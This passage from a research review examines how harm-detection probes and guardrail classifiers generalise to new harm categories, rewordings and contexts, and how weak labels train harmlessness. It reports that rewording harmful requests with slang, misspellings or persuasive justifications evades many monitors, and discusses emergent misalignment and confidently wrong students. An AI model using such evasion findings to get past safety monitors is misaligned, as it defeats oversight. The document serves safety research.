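A missing direction and a misplaced threshold can each give a detection rate of 52 per cent when averaged with a training category, but they need different remedies. A missing direction requires labelled harmful examples of the new category, while a misplaced threshold can be reset using only some harmless prompts on the same subject. Scores can also shift upwards. If harmless prompts in the new category averaged 4 and harmful ones 8, the probe would catch every harmful prompt but also block 99 per cent of the harmless ones.

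Resetting the threshold works only if the filter can identify each prompt's subject. In the example, applying the new threshold of −2.36 to every subject would flag 99 per cent of the harmless prompts in the old categories. If all subjects share one threshold, differences in score level between them have much the same effect as ranking harmful and harmless prompts less accurately.

### Three kinds of change

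For a probe trained on requests for help with fraud, all worded as questions, a question asking for help with hate speech is a *new category*. A fraud request in slang, or worded as an instruction, is *new phrasing*. A question from an auditor who wants to recognize the same fraud is a *new context* for the same material, and the correct label also changes.

Only testing a probe on a new category of harm shows whether learning about some harms helps it detect others. Testing it on new phrasing shows whether it learned the style of its training data, and testing it in a new context shows whether it can tell harmful text from harmless text about a dangerous subject. A probe could fail either of these last two tests even if the model represented all harms along the same direction.

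### New datasets and new phrasing

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on the last-token activations of seven chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The training data combined Alpaca with one of two sets of harmful prompts, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. Accuracy was above 98 per cent on new prompts from the same datasets, but the researchers reported drops of 15 to 99 points on other datasets.

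Accuracy fell by 56 to 99 points on harmful prompts from the AdvBench and HarmBench benchmarks, and one probe detected none of the HarmBench prompts. It fell by only 4 to 21 points on Dolly, a set of harmless instructions. The probes mostly classified the new prompts as harmless, whether or not they were.

Each of these test sets contains only harmful or only harmless prompts, and the paper reports no AUROC, so a bad threshold could explain much of the collapse. Some results hint at a worse problem, that the probes rank harmless prompts above harmful ones. In Llama 3.1 70B, the probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged 5.4 per cent of the harmless Dolly prompts but only 0.5 per cent of the harmful HarmBench ones. In nine of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged Dolly prompts more often than HarmBench ones. Even so, the 70B model's probe could still rank most prompts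 correctly. Its AUROC could be as high as 0.95 if nearly all the harmful prompts scored just under the threshold and above the remaining harmless ones.

Wang and colleagues' follow-up tests say more about what the probes had learned:

- A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases reached 84 to 100 per cent accuracy on the original datasets, so the probes could have done well there without any grasp of harm.
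- The researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt and keep its structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still called 63 to 92 per cent of these harmless prompts malicious.
- When GPT-4o then reworded the harmless versions, the probes classified 83 to 100 per cent of them correctly.
- On XSTest's safe but alarming-sounding prompts, the probes raised false alarms 40 to 80 per cent of the time.

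The probes therefore relied heavily on sentence structure and alarming words. A likely reason for the low detection rates is that ForbiddenQuestions contains questions, while AdvBench contains mostly instructions, the same form as the harmless Alpaca prompts. But the researchers paraphrased only the harmless versions. Paraphrasing the harmful originals too would have shown whether the probes detect any harm without the familiar phrasing.

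This is mainly a test of new phrasing. AdvBench and HarmBench may contain a different mix of harms from the training sets, but the researchers didn't separate prompts by category, and the follow-up tests used the same datasets. When asked directly whether a prompt was harmful, three of the models were right on 96 to 100 per cent of both the harmful and the harmless sets. The information was therefore available in those models, but probes trained on one pair of datasets failed to pick it out.

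The results are milder when a classifier is trained on several datasets and tested on one that was left out. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested classifiers of malicious prompts this way, and *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) reports that their AUROC fell by 8 to 16 points. Of the 50 sparse-autoencoder features with the largest weights, 28 per cent were shortcuts that lost their value when a dataset was left out. Some of these shortcuts separated malicious from benign prompts well in the full data, so a simple check would not have exposed them. *When Benchmarks Lie* found no proof that such features cause the fall in AUROC. *Prompted to Discriminate* reduced the problem by instructing the model to classify each input and then reading the model's activations. This made the classes easier to separate across datasets, even when the labels in the instruction were meaningless. An instruction had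 similarly improved the transfer of truth probes.

Probes can also keep part of their advantage over text classifiers on new data. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, probes trained on XSTest had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93 on that dataset, compared with 0.73 for the best text classifier. On OR-Bench, which has prompts by different writers, the probes scored 0.67 to 0.84 and the text classifier scored 0.64. At the default probability threshold of 0.5, the probes would have blocked about a third of the benign requests that sound dangerous.

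### Detection at a matched false-alarm rate

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, ran a cleaner test of phrasing on 15 chat models. They used existing requests in new wordings that made harmful requests look harmless and harmless ones look harmful. For example, harmful requests came with misspellings, slang or a respectable-sounding justification, and harmless ones contained a violent-sounding word. They set each probe's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model itself refused, typically 4.5 per cent. This let them compare each probe with the model's refusals, which caught 32 per cent of the harmful prompts.

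On familiar data, all the activation probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998. On the reworded prompts, Latent Guard, a detector that Zhao and colleagues built from their harm score, had a median AUROC of 0.62 and caught 23 per cent of the harmful prompts. Training it on 2,000 examples per class instead of 100 raised the AUROC only from 0.63 to 0.65. An ordinary linear probe trained on 2,000 examples per class had a higher AUROC, 0.81, but caught 31 per cent of the harmful prompts, about the same as refusal. A classifier trained on the same examples, which used a small text-embedding model instead of the chat model's activations, also caught about 31 per cent.

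Latent Guard did poorly partly because its scores didn't separate harmful requests from harmless ones well. In one comparison, the same elaborate wrapping surrounded harmful and harmless requests. Mishra and colleagues added the share of harmful requests that each classifier passed to the share of harmless ones that it flagged. Random guessing gives a sum of 1 at any threshold. Latent Guard's sums ranged from 0.78 to 0.96, while those of Llama Guard 3, a separately trained safety classifier, were 0.50. Some models passed too many harmful requests and others flagged too many harmless ones, so moving the threshold would only have traded one error for the other.

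The linear probe's results also depended on which harmless prompts were used to set its threshold. With the threshold set on harmless prompts containing alarming words, the probe caught 47 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than refusal did, but it also flagged 59 per cent of the harmless prompts with elaborate wrapping, against 4 per cent for refusal. With the threshold set on the wrapped prompts, it caught 8 points fewer than refusal. A "fixed false-alarm rate" therefore holds only for the kind of harmless prompt used to set it. In a held-out-category test, researchers need to decide whether to measure false alarms on everyday instructions or on harmless questions about the held-out subject.

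All these prompts belonged to familiar kinds of harm, so the study doesn't show how the probes would do on a new kind. How the probes compared with refusal also depended on the wording of the requests. Refusal caught only 5 per cent of harmful requests that came with a persuasive justification, while some probes caught up to 26 per cent. But refusal caught 65 per cent of requests with simple changes of wording, more than most probes did.

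### The same material in a new context

Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested whether probes can tell harmful requests from legitimate ones about the same material. The main test set contains 70 pairs, each with one harmful and one legitimate request. In a pair about malware, for instance, one request might ask for help deploying a malicious program and the other for help analysing it after an attack. Language models drafted the requests, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled every pair by hand.

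The probes were difference-in-means directions computed from 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts in five models. Schwarz set each threshold so the probe would detect about 95 per cent of another 100 AdvBench prompts, then kept the direction and threshold fixed. The probes were nearly perfect on the remaining AdvBench prompts and the safe prompts from XSTest.

| Model | AUROC on broad data | AUROC on the pairs | Harmful requests detected | Legitimate requests blocked | Average error at the old threshold | Average error with a refitted threshold |
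|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 100% | 99% | 49% | 33% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 99% | 99% | 50% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 94% | 81% | 44% | 23% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 100% | 97% | 49% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 94% | 69% | 37% | 23% |

The average error is the mean of the share of harmful requests missed and the share of legitimate ones blocked, so a filter that blocks everything has an average error of 50 per cent. For the last column, Schwarz kept the same direction but chose a new threshold on some of the pairs and applied it to the others.

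The last two columns separate error due to the threshold's position from error due to poor ranking. Refitting the threshold removed 14 to 21 points of error. The other 23 to 33 points remained because the scores of harmful and legitimate requests overlap. On the broad data the same error was under 4 per cent, so most of the increase comes from ranking, though the threshold also contributed substantially.

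Part of the overlap comes from differences between subjects. The harmful request scored higher than its legitimate partner in 83 to 93 per cent of pairs, clearly higher than the AUROCs, which compare every harmful request with every legitimate one. Some subjects evidently raise the scores of both requests in a pair, so a legitimate question about one subject can outscore a harmful request about another. The probes seem to respond mostly to how dangerous the subject is, and less to what the user wants to do.

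The balance between false alarms and missed harmful requests also depended on how Schwarz fitted the probe. Logistic regression and two nonlinear classifiers, trained on the same 200 prompts, blocked no more than 21 per cent of the legitimate requests but detected only 20 to 67 per cent of the harmful ones. Detection rates alone would make the original probes look far more robust than these classifiers.

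Classifiers easily learned the missing distinction from suitable labels. Those trained on some of the pairs had AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.995 on the others, in the three models tested, and 0.93 to 0.98 on two further collections of pairs. A word-counting classifier trained on the same labels had an AUROC of 0.955, and adding the activations did not measurably improve it, so the wording of the pairs still contains clues to the answer. An automated judge agreed in only 72 per cent of its assessments that the two requests in a pair had the same form.

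More varied training data helped even without labels from the pairs, as mixing sources had with refusal directions. Schwarz fitted two other kinds of probe to a collection of about 4,000 requests covering 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories. With thresholds set on that collection, the probes detected 87 to 97 per cent of the harmful requests and blocked 13 to 26 per cent of the legitimate ones. On the other three collections of pairs, they detected less, 56 to 91 per cent. Schwarz also changed how the activations were read, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the wider range of categories.

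The same study shows that a low false-alarm rate on one benchmark of harmless prompts does not guarantee a low rate on another. The original probes blocked at most 1.2 per cent of XSTest's safe prompts, but at the same threshold their false-alarm rates on Schwarz's pairs were 69 to 99 per cent. Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40 to 80 per cent of XSTest's safe prompts.

### Studies that hold out whole categories

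Few studies have held out whole categories. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, trained harm probes on seven categories of XSTest and tested them on the eighth. The AUROC ranged from 0.78, for discrimination, to nearly 1. A probe carried over from a different model scored 0.75 on discrimination, so the difficulty probably isn't specific to one probe.

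If the scores of both classes were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.78 would mean catching only 29 per cent of the harmful prompts at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. But 0.78 is the worst of eight results, and most XSTest categories describe why a safe prompt sounds dangerous, for example because it contains a word with two meanings or a figure of speech. Holding out one of those is closer to testing the probe on new phrasing than on a new kind of harm. Discrimination is among the few categories that name a harm. A large residual specific to hate would explain why it is the hardest, but one category is too little evidence to tell.

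In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) trained a moderation classifier, which reads the text of a prompt directly, on the WildGuardMix training set with four randomly chosen topics removed. They compared it with the same classifier trained on the full set. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful prompts detected with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful. WildGuardMix assigns these topics only to unsafe prompts, so every flagged prompt within a topic should be harmful, and the F1 score can be converted into a detection rate.

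| Topic | F1 with the topic in training | F1 with the topic removed | Implied detection with the topic | Implied detection without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 | 77% | 45% |
| Disinformation | 98.9 | 98.9 | 98% | 98% |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 | 82% | 80% |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 | 97% | 100% |

Performance barely dropped on three of the four topics. Islam and Surdeanu conclude that the classifier had learned something general about unsafe requests, and that copyright was a tolerable exception. But the classifier detected fewer than half of the copyright requests, which seems more serious than one would guess from the F1 score of 62.2.

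The held-out topics that the classifier still detected were similar to topics in the training data. When disinformation was removed, the classifier still saw prompts about causing harm by spreading misinformation, which WildGuardMix lists as a separate topic. Requests about violence probably have a lot in common with the remaining toxic and unsafe material. Copyright has no obviously similar topic, and a request to reproduce a protected text doesn't sound dangerous. This pattern is consistent with a general harm component plus features that a few categories share. If so, a category can safely be left out of training only if the data still includes a similar one.

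These figures are also limited because the test doesn't fix the false-alarm rate, so one classifier could detect more harmful prompts simply by flagging more prompts overall. The test covers only four topics, probably with few prompts in each. The classifier also learns its own representation during training, so its results may differ from those of a probe on a chat model's activations.

Papers more often report results by category for classifiers that had no topic held out of training. *Poly-Guard* (2025) found that guardrail models averaged an F1 of 0.715 on hate speech in a test set based on Instagram's rules, but 0.273 on identity misrepresentation. It attributes such gaps to risks that the developers' training data neglected. The category could equally be harder or less clearly defined, and telling these explanations apart would require a version of each model trained on more examples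 of misrepresentation. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared guardrails on 15 unsafe categories and concluded that different threats need different decision boundaries, which a single model has trouble combining. The amount of training data seems to matter for chat models as well. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), models trained on pairs of better and worse replies responded harmfully to 29.7 per cent of prompts in categories that made up under 5 per cent of the training data, compared with 16.5 per cent in the others.

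### Held-out categories and weak labels

A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study of probes or moderation classifiers that both holds out whole harm categories and trains on weak labels. Islam and Surdeanu come closest in one respect, because GPT-4o-mini labeled which words in a prompt are unsafe. But the labels for whole prompts came with the dataset and were of the same quality in both versions of the experiment.

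The gap matters because a weak supervisor may mark hate speech as harmless, which is worse than leaving it out. In the earlier example with a shared coordinate of 2, hate prompts scored a fifth as high as fraud prompts when all the hate prompts were labeled harmless. If the hate prompts were missing from the training data, the difference-in-means would be (2, 0, 2), and they would score half as high as fraud prompts. With no shared coordinate, hate prompts would score the same as harmless prompts if they were missing, and lower if they were mislabeled. Testing a probe on a held-out category therefore probably overestimates how well it would detect that category if its supervisor had labeled it harmless.

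A study could measure the difference by training three probes on otherwise identical data: one with correct labels for every category, one with hate removed and one with hate labelled as harmless. Using Park and colleagues' matched pairs, it could separately report the AUROC within the held-out category, detection at the old threshold and detection at a reset threshold. The reset thresholds would be rough, because with 100 harmless prompts per category, a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent rests on only five prompts. The study should also hold out related categories together. If adult content stays in the training data, its direction could detect most hate requests, which would hide the effect of leaving hate out.

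## Training strong models to be harmless from weak labels

Unlike a probe, fine-tuning changes the model's activations. A model fine-tuned on flawed labels for fraud might therefore also become more careful about hate speech, or it might learn the flaws in the labels.

### The original weak-to-strong experiments

Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, before any chat training. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. They tested the models on three kinds of task. The language tasks were 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, each converted to yes-or-no questions. In the chess task, the model had to find the best first move in a puzzle. In the reward-modelling task, it had to predict which of several ChatGPT replies people preferred. Developers use reward models to score a chat model's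 replies during training, so this task is the closest of the three to how models learn to be harmless.

The table shows the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling that the student closes. The second column gives the results when the researchers simply fine-tuned the student on the supervisor's labels.

| Task | PGR with simple fine-tuning | PGR as the student grows | What helped |
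|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | rises | rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 when supervisor and student are close in size | falls | training a chain of models of increasing size |
| Reward modelling | about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | stays low | extra training on the replies without labels |

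This spread makes it hard to say whether harmlessness is harder to elicit than capabilities in general. A PGR of 0.2 for harmlessness would be low compared with most of the language tasks but high compared with reward modelling. Compared with chess, it could be either, depending on the sizes of the two models. The chess results also show that a single, well-defined skill can be hard to elicit from weak labels.

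Burns and colleagues left open why the PGR was low for reward modelling. One possible reason is that traits made up of many concepts are harder to elicit, since a preference between two replies can depend on accuracy, tone and harm together. Another is that the models didn't represent the preference saliently enough. When the researchers first trained the student to predict the text of the replies, ignoring which ones people preferred, the PGR rose by about 0.1 to 0.2. They compared this student with a ceiling model that had received the same extra training, so the rise doesn't just reflect a generally better model. When they also stopped training at the best moment, which requires correct labels to identify, the PGR reached 0.3 to 0.4, comparable with the other two tasks.

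The confidence method had the largest effect on the language tasks. It adds a term to the training objective that reinforces the student's predictions even where they contradict the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. For harmlessness, this would help where the student already recognizes a harm that the supervisor missed, but it could do damage where the supervisor's label reflects a policy choice. If a company wants its model to decline lobbying requests and the student classifies them as harmless, the confidence term would reinforce that classification.

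Students also copied some of their supervisors' errors. With unlimited data, a student that fits the weak labels should copy its supervisor perfectly and have a PGR of zero, so the gains depend partly on keeping training short. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy on the true labels was highest gave a PGR about 0.15 higher than training to the end. Larger students copied fewer of the errors than smaller ones.

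Burns and colleagues warn that this may not last, because future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. The warning seems especially relevant to harm, because models learn from a vast amount of text in which people judge one another's conduct. A strong model may therefore represent people's usual blind spots about harm as clearly as harm itself. The same text could also make harmlessness easier to elicit today than a skill no person has demonstrated.

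### Direct tests on safety and toxicity

*A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* (Ye, Xiao and Hui, 2024) applied the same design to safety, using very small models. For the safety task, GPT-2 small supervised GPT-2 medium in telling unsafe prompts from safe ones. The 6,421 unsafe prompts came from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and S-Eval. Those benchmarks had too few safe prompts, so the researchers wrote more with ChatGPT's help, bringing the number of safe prompts to 5,047.

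For toxicity, the researchers trained GPT-1 and GPT-2 on text with low toxicity scores. The models then continued sentences taken from the web, and an automated service scored how toxic the continuations were.

| Task | Weak supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying unsafe prompts | 0.725 | 0.750 | 0.863 | 0.18 |
| Identifying unsafe prompts, with several supervisors voting on the labels | 0.731 | 0.754 | 0.863 | 0.17 |
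| Average toxicity of continuations | 0.259 | 0.222 | 0.200 | 0.63 |

The paper reports a PGR of 0.373 for toxicity, but that is the share of the gap that remained. Its formula gives a PGR of (0.222 − 0.259)/(0.200 − 0.259) = 0.63.

With the corrected figure, the PGRs of two traits that both count as harmlessness differ by a factor of more than three in the same paper. The PGR of harmlessness therefore depends on which part of harmlessness one measures. The models and measures also differ between the two results, so the comparison doesn't show that toxicity is easier to elicit than the recognition of unsafe prompts.

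The safety result is also fragile. The student beat its supervisor by 2.5 points, but the standard error of that difference would be about 2 points if the test set had 1,000 prompts and the two models made independent errors. Voting improved both models but slightly lowered the PGR because the supervisor gained more, so a safer model can have a lower PGR.

Ye and colleagues criticized earlier work for using yes-or-no classification instead of practical alignment tasks, but their safety task is also yes-or-no classification. A model that labels a prompt as unsafe may still answer it. In the third task, legal reasoning, the student judged whether an excerpt from a privacy policy was relevant to a question. The student again did better than its supervisor, but the task tests reading and has little to do with harm.

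### Harmlessness as a preference between replies

In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters on CAI-Harmless, a dataset that gives a preferred reply and a rejected one for each prompt. The models had to score the preferred reply higher. The researchers fine-tuned the supervisors on 4,000 examples with correct labels, used them to label another 4,000 for training the students, and tested the students on a final 4,000.

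Better supervisors produced better students, but the supervisors were already so accurate that they left only a small gap to recover. The smallest GPT-2 model was right 90.95 per cent of the time and the smallest Pythia model 92.45 per cent. Even a ceiling of 100 per cent would leave gaps of only 9.05 and 7.55 points, so one point of student accuracy would change the PGR by at least 0.11 or 0.13. Such high accuracy from tiny models also suggests that the preferred reply can often be identified by a simple feature, such as a polite refusal. A student could learn to recognize that feature without representing any kind of harm.

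Longer training on the weak labels made the students worse. The largest GPT-2 model eventually fell below the 90.95 per cent of its supervisor, the smallest, which means a negative PGR. Yao and colleagues derived a bound that helps explain this. In simplified form,

student's error ≥ supervisor's error − C × √(disagreement between student and supervisor)

where C is a constant, and both error and disagreement measure how far apart two sets of predicted probabilities are. Suppose the supervisor's error is 0.30 and C is 1. If the disagreement is 0.04, the student's error can't be below 0.10. If further training reduces the disagreement to 0.01, the limit rises to 0.20. A student can improve on its supervisor only by disagreeing with it, and training on weak labels reduces disagreement.

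The bound uses averages over all the data, so it doesn't show which examples the student and supervisor disagree on. If a supervisor labels fraud perfectly but mislabels hate speech, the student should disagree with it only about hate speech. But two students could disagree with the supervisor equally often, one by correcting its mistakes on hate speech and the other by making new mistakes on fraud.

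### Confident errors where the supervisor is unsure

Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, studied training methods closer to those used for chat models. They used Llama models and two datasets of human preferences between replies, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF. They trained a weak model on human labels, had it relabel new pairs of replies, and trained a strong model on those new labels. They trained each model either by supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies or by reinforcement learning, in which a reward model scores the replies the model generates.

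The researchers gave each model a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each test pair, based on how much more probability the model assigned to the reply that people preferred than to the other reply. A score below 0.5 is an error. The table gives the share of the strong model's errors in which it was confidently wrong (a score below 0.25) while the weak model was unsure (between 0.25 and 0.75).

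| Weak model's training | Strong model's training | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | 1.9% | 16.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | 45.7% | 7.3% |

On both datasets, strong models trained by reinforcement learning made more of these errors. The worst combination differed between the datasets, so the effect also depends on how the weak model learned and which pairs it is unsure about. Osooli and colleagues call the errors "blind-spot deception", but the measure is based only on confidence and isn't evidence that a model intends to deceive anyone.

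They also report that these errors became more common as the strong model's scores became more spread out, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the eight combinations. Part of this follows from how the errors are defined, because a wider spread would put more scores below 0.25 even if the supervisor's uncertainty played no role. If scores centre on 0.5, a score of 0.25 is about two standard deviations from the centre when the standard deviation is 0.12, as in the first row for PKU-SafeRLHF, but less than one when it is 0.30, as in the last row.

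The measure excludes mistakes that both models make with confidence, which for label coverage are more worrying than mistakes made when the supervisor's confidence is low. If a supervisor confidently labels all hate speech as acceptable and the strong model learns to do the same, the strong model's errors don't count as blind-spot errors. The measure also doesn't use a ceiling model, so it can't be converted into a PGR.

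These three studies show that students can sometimes improve on weak supervision of safety, at least in small models. But none of the studies breaks its main results down by harm category, so an average improvement could come entirely from categories that the supervisor already labeled fairly well.

### Training on one harm and testing on another

Studies of ordinary safety training provide more evidence about categories of harm, though their labels aren't weak. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral 7B to be helpful without any safety training. More than 90 per cent of its replies to the harmful requests in HarmBench were unsafe. They then fine-tuned it on 500 ordinary helpful examples and 500 safety examples, which covered many kinds of harm for "broad" models and only harassment or only illegal activity for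 "narrow" ones.

To write the safety examples, the researchers had a 405-billion-parameter model criticize and revise harmful replies according to a constitution, or written set of principles. They used four constitutions, based on consequentialism, duty-based (deontological) ethics, virtue ethics and subordination to human authority. They removed prompts about weapons from the harassment data and prompts about misinformation from the illegal-activity data to test the models on harms missing from their training.

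All eight narrow models became much safer, both on HarmBench as a whole and in the held-out categories, so training on one category partly transferred to others. The worst model, trained on harassment with the subordinate constitution, gave harmful replies about 56 percentage points less often than the starting model, but it still gave them to at least a third of the requests. The narrow models were less safe than the corresponding broad ones.

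Transfer also depended on the constitution. The virtue ethics model was the safest overall of the broad models, while the consequentialist model was the safest of those trained on harassment alone. However, that narrow consequentialist model did worse on misinformation than the narrow models trained on duty or virtue, even though the three broad models did equally well there. Two sets of labels covering the same category can therefore differ in how far their effect spreads.

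Two things make it unclear what transferred. "Illegal activity" is a wide category that probably overlaps with several others in HarmBench, and the researchers describe removing only one other category from each narrow set. The training may also have made the models more likely to refuse in general, since the decision to refuse seems to be largely shared between kinds of request. HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The 500 helpful examples should limit this tendency to refuse, but testing the same models on harmless requests that sound alarming would be a better check.

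One result suggests that training changed more than refusal. Del Pinal and colleagues asked the models whether they agreed with 360 statements about ethics. Models trained on consequentialist replies became more utilitarian and less inclined to follow fixed moral rules, while duty-based replies had the opposite effect. Both patterns also appeared after narrow training, though less sharply for the consequentialist model. A general increase in refusals would not produce opposite changes in opinion. However, the models may have learned a style of moral argument from the revised replies, and the results for the subordinate constitution were much less clear.

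### Uneven data and the full matrix

Safety data usually contain some examples of every category of harm, but *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* found more harmful replies in categories with little training data. Physical harm made up 12.2 per cent of the training prompts, and the models replied harmfully to 8.3 per cent of test prompts in that category. Economic harm made up 3.4 per cent of the training prompts, and the rate of harmful replies was 32.6 per cent.

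Harmful-response rates depend on more than the amount of data. Prompts that didn't clearly belong to any harm category made up 10.6 per cent of the training data but had a harmful-response rate of 51.8 per cent. The models or the judge may be uncertain about what counts as harmful in such prompts. Excluding this group would lower the rate for well-represented categories from 16.5 to about 14 per cent and make the disadvantage of rare categories look larger.

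A staged version of the training reduced the rate of harmful replies from 29.7 to 7.5 per cent in rare categories and from 16.5 to 4.4 per cent in common ones. The rate in rare categories was still about 1.7 times the rate in common ones, only slightly below the earlier ratio of 1.8.

The most informative design would train a separate model on each category of harm and test every model on every category. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) does this with Llama and Gemma models, using five training categories (crime, hate, health, legal and sexual content) and test prompts from SORRY-Bench. But its method is meant to make a model refuse one kind of request without changing how it responds to other kinds. Low transfer between categories would therefore show that the method works, not that the harms are naturally separate.

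The choice of test prompts can also strongly affect the results. Crime covers 18 of SORRY-Bench's classes, while health covers only one. That class has about ten prompts, so a single changed reply can move the health result by around ten percentage points. Another class appears under both hate and sexual content, which would make those two categories look more closely related than they are.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) handles overlap between harm categories more carefully. The researchers used prompts from one category to select a small set of a model's weights, removed those weights, and measured harmful replies in another category. A judge model assigned each prompt to every category it fitted. The researchers then dropped prompts that belonged to both categories and checked the rest by hand. They compared two categories only if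 at least 50 prompts were left. The paper concludes that the same mechanism generates harmful replies across types of harm, which would help explain why safety training on one category reduces harmful replies in others.

It also separately measures whether the model writes harmful content, refuses, can detect that a request is harmful, and can explain why. Studies of weak labels would benefit from measuring these separately too. A student might stop writing malware because it refuses more often or because it now recognizes malware requests, and only better recognition would help much with a new harm that it doesn't yet recognize.

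### Emergent misalignment

The clearest sign that harmlessness might behave as one trait is *emergent misalignment*, which Betley and colleagues named and described in 2025. According to Del Pinal and colleagues' summary of this line of work, fine-tuning a model on bad behaviour in a narrow class of tasks can make it behave badly in general, in ways that fit the narrow examples.

One explanation is the *persona selection model*, in which a language model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, and later training mostly selects and refines one of them. If a model is trained to behave badly in one kind of task, the simplest character that fits is one who also behaves badly in other tasks. If the same holds for good behaviour, training on harmless replies in a few categories could select a character who avoids harm in general. Weak labels would then only need to be enough to select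 that character, and the model would not have to learn harmlessness separately for each category.

A simplified example shows why the evidence may be less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose a model's tendency to reply harmfully to requests about fraud is the sum of two numbers, one shared by all harms and one specific to fraud. At a total of −4 the model almost never replies harmfully, at 0 it does half the time, and at 4 it almost always does. Both numbers affect replies about fraud equally, so training on those replies with ordinary gradient descent changes both by the same amount.

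Suppose a safe model is at −4 in every category, and we train it to be harmful on fraud until it reaches 4 there. The shared number rises by 4, which moves every other category to 0, where half of the replies are harmful. If we instead start with an unsafe model at 4 in every category and train it to be harmless on fraud until it reaches −4 there, the shared number falls by 4 and every other category again ends at 0. The transfer is equally strong in both cases, but most people would call the first result a broad collapse and would not call the second model harmless.

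Narrow training can therefore make a model much more or much less harmful. Even a large improvement may not make it safe, because a safe model has to avoid harm in every category. Del Pinal and colleagues' narrow models, for example, improved greatly but still gave many harmful replies.

Experiments on emergent misalignment use examples chosen to show the same kind of bad behaviour, while weak labels are a mix of right and wrong. Random errors mainly weaken the training signal. But if a supervisor approves harmful replies about one subject, those replies are a narrow set of consistently bad examples, much like the ones that cause emergent misalignment. In the toy model, correct labels for fraud would lower the shared number while wrong labels for hate speech would raise it. A strongly shared trait might then spread the effects of the supervisor's mistakes as well as those of its correct labels.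 None of the studies above tests this, and it would be worth testing before relying on narrow safety data.

### What a fair comparison would hold equal

Published PGRs can't show whether harmlessness is harder to elicit than a single capability. Ye and colleagues reported a PGR of 0.18 for safety, well below the 0.5 that Burns and colleagues often found on language tasks. But Burns and colleagues used far larger students, and their PGRs rose with student size.

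A fair comparison would use the same supervisor and student for both traits. If the capability were recognizing whether a review is positive, for example, researchers could adjust the difficulty of the examples and the amount of supervisor training until the weak labels were 75 per cent accurate and the ceiling was 90 per cent on both tasks. That 15-point gap would leave room to measure improvement, unlike the gap of less than 10 points in Yao and colleagues' experiment. The ceiling model would also have to receive any extra training given to the student, as in Burns and colleagues' reward-modelling test.

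The harm and sentiment tasks would also have to match in amount of data and length of training, because students copy more of their supervisors' errors as they train longer. If the harm task had twice as many examples, a lower PGR on it might only mean the student had imitated the weak labels more closely.

Equally accurate labels may not be equally useful, because random errors do less damage than mislabelling a whole category. Researchers could therefore compare harmlessness with sentiment in two ways. They could give both tasks the same pattern of errors, to test whether harmlessness is inherently harder to elicit, or keep the errors that real supervisors make, to test whether it is harder in practice. If real supervisors tend to miss whole categories of harm, models might learn harmlessness as well as sentiment in the first test but much less well in the second.

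Both tasks should also use the same measure, because accuracy on yes-or-no questions, where guessing scores 50 per cent, isn't comparable with the toxicity of generated text or with finding one chess move among many. A classification test could come first, followed by a test of the student's own replies, including its replies to harmless requests, to check for excessive refusal. The results for harm should include a separate PGR for each category.

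The comparison needs more than one capability, because PGRs varied so much between language tasks, chess and reward modelling. It would also help to include a capability that combines several concepts, such as detecting errors in a text, whether the errors are in spelling, arithmetic or logic. If harmlessness were harder to elicit than sentiment but about as hard as error detection, the likely cause would be that one label covers several concepts. If it were harder than both, the cause would more likely be something particular to harm, such as disagreement about what counts as harmful.

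## How many harm categories weak labels must cover

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that varies how many harm categories a set of weak labels covers. A small model can still show what the answer depends on. It is only an illustration, and it assumes that every pair of categories overlaps equally. Each category's harm direction is

√r × shared part + √(1 − r) × own part

where every part has length one and is perpendicular to all the others. As before, the cosine between two categories is the squared length of the shared part, which is r. In Qwen2, it averaged 0.6 between hate and the other categories.

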